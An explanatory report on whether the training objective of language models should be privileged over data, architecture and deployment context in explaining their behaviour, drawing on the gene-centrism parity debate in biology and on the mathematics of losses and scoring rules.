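# Whether the training objective is privileged over data, architecture and deployment context in explaining AI behaviour

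## How a language model is trained and what shapes its behaviour

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is roughly a word or a piece of one. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If it picks "all", the text becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

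The rules behind these probabilities come from training rather than being written by hand. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program, often billions of them, to raise or lower a quantity called the training objective. People often explain a model by this objective, saying that the model "only predicts the next token" or "maximises reward". But data, architecture and deployment context also shape behaviour, and the subject of this report is whether the objective deserves a special place in explaining it.

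### The ingredients

The adjustable numbers are the model's weights. The architecture is the fixed structure of the network that holds them, which determines which numbers are multiplied together and in what order. Most current language models are "decoder" transformers, which predict at each position using all the earlier positions but none of the later ones. An "encoder" such as BERT fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that the combination of decoder and next-token training has varied little across the major models, so two chatbots that a user compares will usually share both.

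Training normally starts from random weights, and these affect the trained model. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a 2025 experiment by Fehlauer and colleagues on models that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The models' predictions first converged, then diverged, then slowly converged again, though the smaller models converged less in this last phase.

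The training data are the text the model trains on, and later the worked examples and tasks. The loss is a function that scores how far the model's output is from a target, and training lowers it. The optimiser is the rule that turns this score into a change in the weights. The deployment context is everything supplied when somebody uses the finished model, such as the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any tools.

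### The next-token loss

In its usual form, given for example in *PretrainRL* (2026), the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\sum_{i}\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is a passage drawn from the data $D$, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before that token, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $P_\theta$ is the probability the network gives with those weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over passages. Trott uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and". If the next word is "sugar", a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 on that word, while a model that gave it 0.01 incurs a loss of about 4.6.

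In the formula, $D$ is the data and $P_\theta$ is the architecture with its weights. People use "the loss" for both the scoring rule (minus the logarithm of the probability) and its average over the data. When we ask whether the loss matters more than the data, we have to mean the scoring rule, because the average already depends on the data.

### One training step

The essay *next token prediction is a misleading term* splits the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" into training pairs, matching "The" with "cat", "The cat" with "sat", and so on. Training processes all the positions in parallel, and at each one the network receives the actual preceding words, even if it would have written different ones.

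The last pair has the context "The cat sat on the" and the target "mat". In this invented example, only four words can follow, and the current weights give "floor" a probability of 0.5, "mat" 0.2, "sofa" 0.2 and "moon" 0.1. The loss on this pair is $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.61.

The network computes a raw score for each word and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that the slope of this loss with respect to the scores is the predicted distribution minus the target distribution. Training moves against the slope, so the step pushes the score of "mat" up by 0.8 units and the scores of "floor", "sofa" and "moon" down by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

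But training cannot set scores directly. It can only change weights, so it works backwards through the network to find how strongly each weight affects each score. The answer depends on the architecture and on the values of all the weights at that moment, and those values go back to the random start and to every earlier step. Then the optimiser acts. In its plainest version, gradient descent, it sets

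$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

where $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that fixes the size of the step. Adam, a common alternative, also keeps a running record of past slopes and rescales each weight's move accordingly.

Changing any one of the ingredients would have changed this training step. If the sentence had ended in "floor", the step would have pushed "floor" up by 0.5 and "mat" down by 0.2. If the loss had been the squared difference between the two distributions, with "mat" still the target, the upward push on "mat" would have been about 0.38 instead of 0.8, and "sofa" and "moon" would hardly have moved. Different starting weights would have given different initial probabilities, and so different pushes. Another architecture would have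 spread the same pushes differently over its weights.

All this concerns one sentence, whereas anyone who wants to explain a model cares about what the step does to its output elsewhere. Ren gives a formula for that too. Let $u$ be the example in the training step and $o$ some other input. To a first approximation, the step changes the log-probabilities on $o$ by

$$\Delta \log p(o) \approx -\eta\; A(o)\; K(o,u)\; G(u)$$

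$G(u)$ is the gap between prediction and target just described, so it depends on the loss, the data and the model's current prediction. $K(o,u)$ measures how similar the two inputs are for this network, that is, how much a weight change that moves the scores on $u$ also moves the scores on $o$. It depends on the architecture and the current weights. $A(o)$ adjusts the result to what the model already predicts on $o$, since probabilities must sum to one. In Ren's demonstration with handwritten digits, one step on an image of a 4 noticeably changed the predictions for an image of a 9 but barely changed those for a 0. The loss was the same for both, and the difference came from $K$.

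The optimiser also affects this similarity. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) expresses the effect of a training step on one passage on the probability of another as the overlap between the two passages' gradients. With Adam, the formula also includes the optimiser's rescaling, which therefore helps determine which passages overlap. Both formulas are good approximations for one small step, but Ren acknowledges that the terms they omit can matter over a long training run.

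The deployment context appears nowhere in the step. It comes in afterwards, through $x_{<i}$, the slot for whatever stands before the next token.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first and longest phase, and it repeats the step above over a vast collection of general text. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose last word a model can get right only by learning something about the world, such as "The square root of 4 is 2" or a sentence saying that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Another of their examples is "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn a bias. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small, old base model. GPT-2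 continued the text as if it were the middle of a sentence in a history book, and invented facts about a president who resigned under fire.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next and uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, each a prompt with a good response. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that the loss is the same next-token loss. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares the formulas for the two stages, which differ because the data are now prompt-response pairs and the sum runs only over the response tokens. After enough of this training, the model tends to answer questions. Many developers add a stage of direct preference optimisation, which uses a different loss and trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150 thousand response pairs for direct preference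 optimisation.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses and each one receives a number, the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded responses more likely and poorly rewarded ones less so. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\; o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

where $q$ is a task from the data, $o$ is now a response written by the model $\pi_\theta$, and $r(o)$ is its reward. Training pushes this average up. The reward may come from a second network trained on people's preferences between responses, or from a fixed rule that checks an answer against a reference. No target text is needed, which is a real change from the earlier stages. What the model trains on now depends on what it already tends to write, and a response it never produces never earns anything.

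Developers can train one base model in several different ways. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers published the data and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. They trained one version of the base model for conversation and another for explicit step-by-step reasoning. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies these alongside a further line, trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model without supervised fine-tuning. All of them share one pretraining run and differ in the training that followed.

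The weights don't change after training ends. A prompt changes the text the network works on and the intermediate values it computes, and a table in lecture slides from UT Austin lists use as the only one of three stages that alters no weights. How a model is used can still change its results a great deal. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

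### What "privileged" can mean

People who call the training objective privileged think it deserves a place in explaining a model's behaviour that data, architecture and other factors do not. This can mean at least three different things, and people can use the remark that a language model "only predicts the next token" to mean any of them.

The claim that a language model only predicts the next token is partly true. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, and the model still returns a distribution over next tokens after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lin accepts this description too, but considers it a mistake to treat it as a complete account, which is what "only" implies.

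One meaning of "privileged" is that the objective affects the model's behaviour more than anything else does. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2025 that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Piper replied that almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the training done after the next-token stage. A reader objected that fine-tuning merely shifts the distribution, and that nearly all the information in the model is already in the base model. They disagree about how much each stage contributes, but neither claim is quite about the objective, because the contents of a base model also depend on its data.

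On another reading, predicting the next token is what the trained model is trying to do, and everything else it appears to do is a means to that. *against llm reductionism* counts this among the conclusions that the phrase "just autocomplete" implies without stating. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, objects that it confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains by survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is thinking about neither. The analogy shows that a system's aims can differ from the objective that shaped it, but leaves open whether they do in a given model. The same question arises about reward and has a separate literature there.

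An aim in this sense is also different from a function, which is what a thing is for. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers sold it and refined it as one. They argue that fine-tuning likewise gives a language model new functions beyond prediction. They may well be right, but a thing can gain a function without having any aims, as Play-Doh did.

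In the remaining sense, the objective is privileged if a good explanation of why a model did something should cite it first. Grzankowski and colleagues test this with two imagined systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and one to give baking advice. Next-token prediction doesn't clearly explain why the baseball system is good on who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and poor on how to whisk an egg, since the baking system does it too. They draw a parallel with a dispute in biology over whether genes should come first in explaining organisms. But the result of the baseball example depends on which systems are compared. Next-token training is an obvious thing to mention when explaining why the baseball system writes sentences while an untrained network of the same design produces gibberish.

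In ordinary argument, people often confuse different claims about the training objective. Someone may start with the true description that each output is a prediction of the next token, then conclude that prediction is all the model is after, and then that its answer to a medical question needs no further explanation. Each step needs its own support. Measuring how much the objective affects behaviour requires changing it while holding the other ingredients fixed. Testing whether a model pursues the objective requires situations in which a model that did so would act differently from one that did not. What an explanation should cite first depends on which difference in behaviour needs explaining.

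## The parity argument, from genes to training objectives

An organism's traits depend on its genes, but also on its enzymes, its food, the temperature it grows up in and often its parents' behaviour. Biologists know this, but many of their explanations cite a gene and leave the other causes in the background. Grzankowski and colleagues compared talk of next-token prediction to the dispute over whether this habit is justified. Critics of the habit rely on the parity argument, which holds that any reason for giving one cause a special place must also be applied to all the others.

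The puzzle behind the dispute is older than genetics. When a dropped cigarette starts a forest fire, people name the cigarette as the cause, even though the fire needed oxygen just as much. Philosophers call this practice of singling out some causes from many "causal selection". In *Causal selection in context*, Farrell (2025) quotes John Stuart Mill, who denied that there is any "scientific ground for the distinction between the cause of a phenomenon and its conditions".

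### Developmental systems theory

Developmental systems theory is a loose family of views about how organisms grow and what they inherit. It owes much to the psychologist Daniel Lehrman, who attacked the idea of innate behaviour in 1953, and to Susan Oyama's book *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985). Griffiths and Stotz's *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory* lists what a new generation receives besides genes, including chemical marks on the DNA, membranes, nests, parental care and habitats. Male brush turkeys build the mounds that incubate their eggs. Young cowbirds need a flock around them to develop normal behaviour. Male scrub jays inherit their fathers' territories, which persist without any bird having made them. Griffiths and Gray argued in 1994 that building a nest, maintaining an old one and settling where trees already have holes are fundamentally similar. In each case,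 natural selection may explain how the nest came to play its part in the animal's development.

Suppose a biologist says genes are special because they carry information about traits, meaning that having the gene changes the probability of the trait. Temperature changes the probability that a turtle will be female, so by this definition it carries information too. The biologist can look for a narrower definition or accept that temperature carries information, but can't keep this one and apply it only to genes. In *Varieties of Parity*, Stegmann (2012) found no account of information that applied to genes alone, although on some accounts very few other things qualified.

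Griffiths and Knight agreed in 1998 that genes do things that temperature and enzymes do not, and dismissed the opposite reading of their position as a parody. They denied only that such differences "justify the metaphysical distinctions currently built upon them". Biologists had distinguished between carriers of information and mere material, between things that get copied and the bodies that carry them, and between controllers and what they control, each time putting genes on one side and everything else on the other.

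"Parity" can therefore mean several things, and Stegmann separates seven of them.

| Version | In what sense genes and other factors are on a par | Stegmann's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | Development needs both | True, and everyone agrees |
| Causal indistinctness | They make the same kind of contribution | False, and the theory's proponents reject it |
| Millean parity | Both are causes, and nothing in reality separates causes from conditions | Contested |
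| Millean capriciousness | As above, and only people's interests decide which cause gets cited | Implausible |
| No dichotomies | They do not fall into two groups, with only genes informing, replicating and controlling | Partly right, though one kind of control may belong mainly to DNA and RNA |
| Informational parity | Any account on which genes carry information also covers some other factors | Holds so far |
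| Distributive parity | Some other factor also plays each role that a gene plays, and the reverse | The reverse is false, the rest doubtful |

Interactionism is compatible with privileging genes, because two causes can both be necessary and still explain different facts. Causal indistinctness is too strong a claim for anyone to defend. The disagreement is over claims stronger than interactionism but weaker than causal indistinctness, and DNA copying illustrates it.

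When a cell copies DNA, an enzyme called polymerase builds a new strand by joining bases, the four chemical letters of DNA, that pair with those on the old strand. Where the old strand has thymine, the new one gets adenine. There would be no new strand without the enzyme, but it joins whichever base fits, so the thymine explains why adenine was added rather than one of the other three bases. The pairing rule would explain this too, since under a different rule thymine would have paired with another base, but the rule is the same at every position and biologists leave it in the background. Stegmann concludes that they follow the principle of citing the factor that explains the contrast in question and also varies. People's interests may determine which contrast they ask about, but not which factor explains it.

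### Lewontin on interacting causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that analysis of variance, the usual method, cannot measure how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from everything else. We therefore cannot use it to privilege whichever has the larger share. The method divides the variation in a population into a part that goes with genetic differences and a part that goes with environmental ones. *Diversity and its causes* recounts Lewontin's point that this division depends on which genotypes and environments occur in the population, and how often. A researcher who assumed that all of them were equally common would get a different answer from one who used the frequencies that history has produced, even though the biology is the same.

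*A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies* gives a numerical example. A gene variant and an exposure have no effect separately, but together they raise a trait by half a standard deviation. The variant occurs in 30% of people and the exposure in 70%. The standard calculation attributes 2.56% of the trait's variance to the gene, 0.47% to the exposure and 1.10% to their interaction, so the gene looks more than five times as important as the exposure. If instead 70% of people carry the variant and 30% have the exposure, the same formulas attribute more of the variance to the exposure than to the gene, although both act on each person as before.

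A person with both the gene and the other cause scores 0.5 higher than they would with neither. Removing either cause removes the whole 0.5, so there is no fact about how much of it came from the gene. There would be such a fact if the two effects simply added up. *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* attributes to Lewontin the general view that nobody can truly divide variation in development among its causes. This is right where the causes interact strongly, but whether they do has to be investigated in each case.

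### Replies in defence of the gene

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, tried to answer Mill and the critics of genetics together, using the idea of an actual difference maker. This is a cause that varies within the group under comparison and accounts for differences in it. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, reproduces the exact conditions. A cause X is *the* actual difference maker for an effect Y in a population if three things hold:

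- individuals with the same X have the same Y;
- giving everyone the same X would remove the differences in Y;
- evening out any other variable would leave Y as it was.

X is merely *an* actual difference maker if evening it out in some individuals would change some values of Y.

The RNA molecules in a single bacterium have different sequences. They were transcribed from different stretches of DNA, but by the same kind of RNA polymerase, because the bacterium has only one. DNA is therefore the actual difference maker for the sequences, while polymerase is only a potential one, meaning that it would make a difference if it varied.

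Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts nearly all of this but denies that it defeats parity. His example is a laboratory population of fruit flies whose eye colours differ because they carry different versions of one gene. Eye colour may also depend on a certain protein, but no fly lacks it. The experimenter's choice of population determines which effect needs explaining, and also which causes vary and so can actually make a difference. Northcott agrees that once the population is fixed, it is a matter of fact which cause actually makes the difference.

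Another objection concerns cases in which the genetic material does not vary. In 1961 Nirenberg and Matthaei put an artificial RNA made of a single repeated base into a cell extract and got a protein chain of a single repeated amino acid. They described the RNA as a template, and Stegmann argues that they were right to, even though all the chains were alike. In some of their trials the RNA stayed the same while the available amino acids changed. The amino acids were then the difference makers, yet the experimenters counted these trials as evidence about the RNA. Weber adds the example of reticulocytes, precursors of red blood cells, which make only haemoglobin. Baxter (2019), in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, replies on Waters's behalf that the relevant population may be the wider one that an experiment represents, where genes do vary. The reply works,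 but it also shows that what counts as the difference maker depends heavily on which population is chosen.

James Woodward's 2010 defence of the gene relies on causal specificity, which is how finely one can control an effect by setting its cause. A dimmer, for example, controls a lamp more finely than a switch does. Woodward defines a specific cause as one with many possible states, each of which leads to one state of the effect. Not too many of them lead to the same state, and together they can produce most states of the effect. DNA meets these conditions for protein sequences to a very high degree, because changing its bases can produce an enormous range of proteins. Because specificity comes in degrees, Weber suggests replacing the division between information-bearing and other causes with a continuum.

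But Weber also found that transfer RNA is about as specific as DNA under Woodward's definition. Transfer RNAs are the molecules that match each three-letter group of bases to an amino acid. If someone kept the messenger RNA fixed and swapped the transfer RNAs after every step, the cell could make any protein of the length set by the messenger RNA. No cell works like this, but Woodward's definition counts every possible intervention, however far-fetched.

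Weber's solution is to count only "biologically normal" interventions, which are changes that a natural process such as mutation could produce and that the organism could survive. Many gene mutations qualify, but a change in the transfer RNAs does not, because it would garble all the cell's other proteins. Of the causes that normal interventions can change, DNA and messenger RNA are the most specific.

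Baxter objects that molecular biologists do engineer transfer RNAs, and learn from it. Her proposal includes any cause that has a fine-grained influence on living processes, whether the change is natural or artificial.

Specificity also fits biologists' own choices less well than its defenders hoped. Farrell discusses phenylketonuria, a disease in which people cannot break down the amino acid phenylalanine. The severity of the symptoms varies finely with the amount of phenylalanine in the diet and only loosely with the particular mutation, yet doctors class it as a genetic disease. But in experiments with wood frog tadpoles, where small increases in the number of predators produced graded changes in body size, the biologists cited the predators. Farrell infers that the aims of an explanation and the choice of causes depend on each other. Researchers with good tools for studying genes tend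 to ask questions that can be answered in terms of genes.

### Specificity in bits

The defenders had treated specificity loosely. Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, gave it a number:

$$I(E;\hat{C}) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C})$$

$H(E)$ is the entropy of the effect, which measures our uncertainty about it in bits. If the effect has $n$ equally likely states, the entropy is $\log_2 n$, so two states give 1 bit and eight give 3. $H(E \mid \hat{C})$ is the average uncertainty that remains after we set the cause to a known value. The hat shows that the cause is set rather than just observed. This matters because a barometer tells us about the weather, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives the number of bits of uncertainty about the effect that control over the cause removes.

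Their best-known example is the fruit fly gene *Dscam*. After a cell copies a gene into RNA, it cuts out some pieces and joins the rest, a process called splicing. Fly neurons can splice the *Dscam* RNA in different ways to produce 38,016 versions of the protein. If all the versions are equally likely, splicing has a specificity of $\log_2 38{,}016$, or about 15.2 bits. The neurons of one fly all have the same *Dscam* gene, so the DNA has a specificity of 0 bits.

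In other cases, the values for splicing and DNA are closer. For two related human genes with three splice versions each, the values are 1.6 bits for splicing and 1 bit for DNA. For a family of about 100 vertebrate genes with about 150 versions each, they are 7.2 and 6.6 bits.

Griffiths and colleagues also show that a cause's specificity is not well defined until we assign a probability to each of its states. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, accepts the measure but uses this point to criticise how they apply it. They wanted to measure the actual variation among cells, but they had no data on real frequencies and assumed that all splice versions were equally common. Using real frequencies would create another problem, because a cause's specificity would then depend on how common its states happened to be.

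Weber prefers to count the relevant possible variation, meaning whatever biologically normal interventions could produce. Mutation could easily change two amino acids in a protein 333 units long within a few generations, which already allows about 22 million sequences, or 24.4 bits. Splicing stays at 15.2 bits because the cell can cut RNA only at sites with the right signals. But the two figures apply to different questions. Mutations over several generations can explain why a fly's proteins differ from those of its descendants, but not why two neurons in the same fly differ, where the DNA still gets 0 bits.

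### The argument applied to training

The works discussed so far are all about biology. The application to machine learning that follows is this report's own reasoning.

The parity argument starts from the premise that several causes produce an outcome together and none is enough alone. This is true of training, since changing any one ingredient would have changed the training step on "The cat sat on the mat".

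The causes also interact. Ren's formula multiplies the gap between prediction and target on one example by that example's similarity to another input. If either is zero, the training step doesn't change the prediction for the other input, just as the gene variant had no effect without the exposure. So there is no general answer to what percentage of the change came from the loss. Lehrman's point about development also applies, because an example's effect depends on how earlier steps have changed the network. Deployment context fits the premise too, although it acts on finished weights.

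The next premise, which isn't specific to biology, is that singling out one of the causes needs a reason. The argument then requires that any reason given also apply to the other causes, and we can only check this for each reason separately.

Several reasons for treating the loss as special also apply to other factors. The network would have stayed random without a loss, and also without data. The loss, the architecture and the optimiser all act at every step of training. Developers deliberately choose both the loss and the data, and operators choose the system prompt. Nearly all language models share the next-token loss, which might suggest that it is part of what they are, but most also share the decoder architecture, and something they all share can't explain how they differ.

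A better reason is that only the training objective makes one output count as better than another; architecture and text alone provide no such ranking. Griffiths and Knight readily accepted differences of this kind, and the parity argument does not remove this one. But it supports less than it seems to, because in pretraining the scoring rule can rank outputs only once the data supplies a target. "Mat" scored better than "floor" because the sentence ended in "mat". Ranking outputs during training also doesn't settle what the network will do with inputs that training never covered.

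So the parity argument defeats several common reasons for privileging the loss and weakens another. It can't show that no good reason exists.

### What corresponds to the gene

Genes, the favoured cause in biology, are inherited and act inside an organism throughout its life. A training loss is not inherited and does not act inside a deployed model, which answers questions without computing it. The closest thing to a genome in a language model is its weights. Every copy of the model has them, and developers pass them on from a base model to its fine-tuned versions. But the loss, the data and the architecture all helped to produce the weights, so privileging the weights would not favour any of the three over the others.

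The loss looks more like a criterion of natural selection. It determines which changes to the weights count as improvements, somewhat as survival and reproduction determine which variants spread. The likeness is closest in reinforcement learning, where the model's own responses are the competing variants. In supervised training, the optimizer follows the gradient of the loss without comparing rival variants.

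Someone who wants to privilege the loss can point out that developmental systems theorists treat genes and nests alike as resources for development, but don't treat natural selection as another resource. They use it to explain why the resources are there. Similarly, data and architecture might be resources, while the loss explains what training makes of them. This objection is fair, so we can't simply substitute the loss for the gene in the biologists' argument.

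However, a selection criterion explains little without an environment. Polar bears and camels both descend from animals that survived and reproduced, so to explain why only camels have humps, we also need to mention the ice and the desert. For a language model in training, the data are the environment. Ancestry matters too, since a bear and a camel would adapt differently to the same desert. The model's counterpart to ancestry is its architecture and current weights.

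In pretraining, the data is the best candidate for a cause with the specificity that Woodward and Weber found in DNA. Replacing one word in a training text changes one target, and a large collection of text allows an enormous number of such replacements, though many would not noticeably change behaviour. The next-token loss is more like polymerase, because it applies the same formula whichever word comes next. The standard defence of the gene, applied to pretraining, would therefore tend to privilege the data over the loss.

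The transfer RNA problem has a counterpart in AI training. A programmer could write a loss that ignored the dataset and contained a full list of desired answers, and could produce almost any behaviour by editing the list. Such a loss may seem to be data under another name, and how far the two are interchangeable is a mathematical question. The problem is less far-fetched in reinforcement learning. A reward based on people's preferences can vary about as finely as those preferences do, so the training objective can be much more specific than in pretraining.

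Weber's test of normality cannot exclude the contrived loss as it stands, because all changes to training are artificial and it makes no sense to ask whether nature could produce them. The nearest substitute is to count the changes developers make in practice that still leave a working model. In pretraining, this favours the data, which developers change far more often than the scoring rule. But the verdict then depends on the industry's current habits. Farrell's warning applies here, because a laboratory that is good at designing rewards will experiment on rewards and find differences in behaviour that come from them.

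### Eight datasets and two losses

The measure in bits shows exactly how the verdict depends on which models we compare. The cases below are invented.

Suppose a developer trains eight models with the same architecture and loss on eight different datasets, and each model behaves differently. If we pick one at random, our uncertainty about its behaviour is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Setting the dataset removes all of this uncertainty, so the data get $3 - 0 = 3$ bits. The loss is the same for all eight models, so setting it removes none of it, and the loss gets $3 - 3 = 0$ bits.

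Another developer trains on one dataset with two losses and gets two models that behave differently. In this case the loss accounts for 1 bit and the data for 0. Both developers' results are correct, but the 3 and the 1 only reflect how many datasets and losses they happened to try, so the results don't show that data are three times as powerful as losses.

| Group compared, all members equally likely | Data | Loss | Both set together |
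|---|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets, one loss, eight behaviours | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| One dataset, two losses, two behaviours | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Eight datasets with each of two losses, sixteen behaviours | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| Two datasets with each of two losses, two behaviours that depend on the pairing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One finished model, four prompts, four behaviours | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

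Lewontin's problem appears in its purest form when behaviour depends only on how data and loss are paired. Suppose a model is polite if it was trained on dataset A with loss 1 or dataset B with loss 2, and rude otherwise. If all four combinations are equally likely, knowing only the dataset or only the loss leaves the chance of politeness at one half, while knowing both determines the behaviour. The single bit of information comes from the combination, so there is no correct way to divide it between data and loss. Real cases will usually be less extreme, and only experiments can show how strongly the causes interact.

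In the last row, the prompt gets 2 bits and everything in training gets 0. The model can respond to prompts only because of its training, but that training is the same for all four behaviours, so it can't explain why they differ.

The measure also depends on frequencies, as Weber complained. Suppose 93% of the models in use were trained on the first of the eight datasets and 1% on each of the others. The data's score would then fall from 3 bits to about 0.56, even though each dataset would still produce the same behaviour as before.

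The result also depends on how we describe the behaviour. All eight models write grammatical sentences, so if we ask only whether they do, there is no uncertainty to remove and every cause gets 0 bits. To explain an ability that they share, we need to compare them with something that lacks it. An untrained network is the natural choice, but it has had neither data nor a loss, so the comparison measures the effect of training as a whole. To isolate the loss, we would need a network with the same architecture and data but a different loss.

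Once the comparison is fixed, the facts determine which cause makes the difference, as Northcott accepted for the fruit flies, so the answers aren't arbitrary. Privileging the loss in general, without choosing a comparison, would mean considering all possible losses and datasets at once. The measure would then need a probability for each of them, and nobody has a principled way to assign those probabilities.

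## What the loss and the data each fix in the mathematics of training

For any one loss and dataset, we can work out which predictions would score best, though nobody can rank all possible losses against all possible datasets. The best-scoring predictions depend on the loss and the data in quite different ways.

### The best possible prediction

Suppose the training text contains "The cat sat on the" many times, and "mat" comes next in 70% of cases. For now we count only whether the next word is "mat". A model that gives "mat" a probability of $p$ then has an average log loss of

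$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this with respect to $p$ is $-0.7/p+0.3/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p=0.7$. Squared error uses the squared distance between $p$ and what happened, counting "mat" as 1 and anything else as 0. Its average is $0.21+(p-0.7)^2$, which is also lowest at $p=0.7$. Absolute error uses the plain distance, and its average is $0.7-0.4p$, which is lowest at $p=1$.

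| Probability given to "mat" | Log loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.61** | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | **0.30** |

A model that minimised absolute error would be certain of "mat", even though the text continues differently three times in ten.

The result for log loss holds for any number of possible next tokens. Let $q$ be the distribution of next tokens that the data contain after some context, and $p$ the model's distribution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, splits the average log loss into two parts:

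$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log p]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. In the table, the entropy is 0.61, and a model that answers 0.9 has a KL divergence of about 0.15, which is added to the entropy.

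A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probabilities give the best average score. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) discusses two alternatives to log loss that meet this condition. The Brier score penalizes squared error summed over all possible tokens, and its average falls short of the maximum by $\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the model's and the data's probabilities for token $i$. The spherical score divides the model's probability for the token that occurred by the length of the model's probability vector. Its average is highest when the model's vector points in the same direction as the data's, and since the probabilities in each vector sum to one, the two vectors must then be equal.

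The probability of a passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that matched the data at every token would also match it over whole passages. Any strictly proper scoring rule applied token by token therefore has the same single optimum, the distribution of the data. Log loss, unlike the other rules, depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This makes it easy to apply to whole passages, because it doesn't require a sum over every passage that might have occurred. That is a practical reason, besides its optimum, for its near-universal use.

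If developers could train models all the way to the optimum, swapping one strictly proper scoring rule for another would not change the model, but changing the data would. Across a group of models trained with different data and different strictly proper rules, the data would therefore account for all the variation, measured in bits. If the group also included models trained with absolute error, which is not a proper rule, the loss would account for some of the bits, because the data determine the ideal answer only once someone has chosen a proper rule.

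Developers sometimes choose an improper loss. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same data with log loss and with a loss of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target token. For an event that either happens or doesn't, this second loss is the absolute error. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.2 on five tests before fine-tuning on mathematics, 22.7 after fine-tuning with log loss, and 36.5 after fine-tuning with $1-p$. On medical reasoning the two losses did about equally well, and on puzzles made of lettering drawn with text characters, models did better with log loss.

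Which loss worked better depended on what pretraining had already taught the model, because the two losses treat surprising tokens differently. If the model gives the target token probability $p$, log loss pushes up that token's score by $1-p$, and the new loss by $p(1-p)$. For a token given a 1% probability, the second push is a hundred times smaller. The models already gave the mathematical training text an average probability of around 0.8 per token, so ignoring the surprising tokens did little harm and may have filtered out noise. For the puzzles the average was about 0.01, so ignoring surprising tokens meant ignoring nearly all the training text. Answers were also marked only as right or wrong, so the tests didn't penalise overconfidence.

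### Exchanging loss for data

Loss and data are interchangeable to a considerable extent, and not only in the contrived case of a loss that lists every desired answer. Tripling the loss on one example has the same effect on the average gradient as putting three copies of the example in the dataset. Tripling the weight of every "mat" changes the ratio of 70 to 30 into 210 to 30, which raises the ideal probability of "mat" from 0.7 to 0.875. The ideal model is the same whether the developer edits the loss or the dataset, so nobody could tell from the model which one was edited.

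*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) proves a more general result for experience replay, a reinforcement learning technique that trains repeatedly on stored experience. Training with one loss on examples picked unevenly has the same expected gradient as training with another loss on examples picked evenly. For instance, picking examples in proportion to their current errors and using absolute error pushes the model, on average, in the same direction as picking evenly and using squared error.

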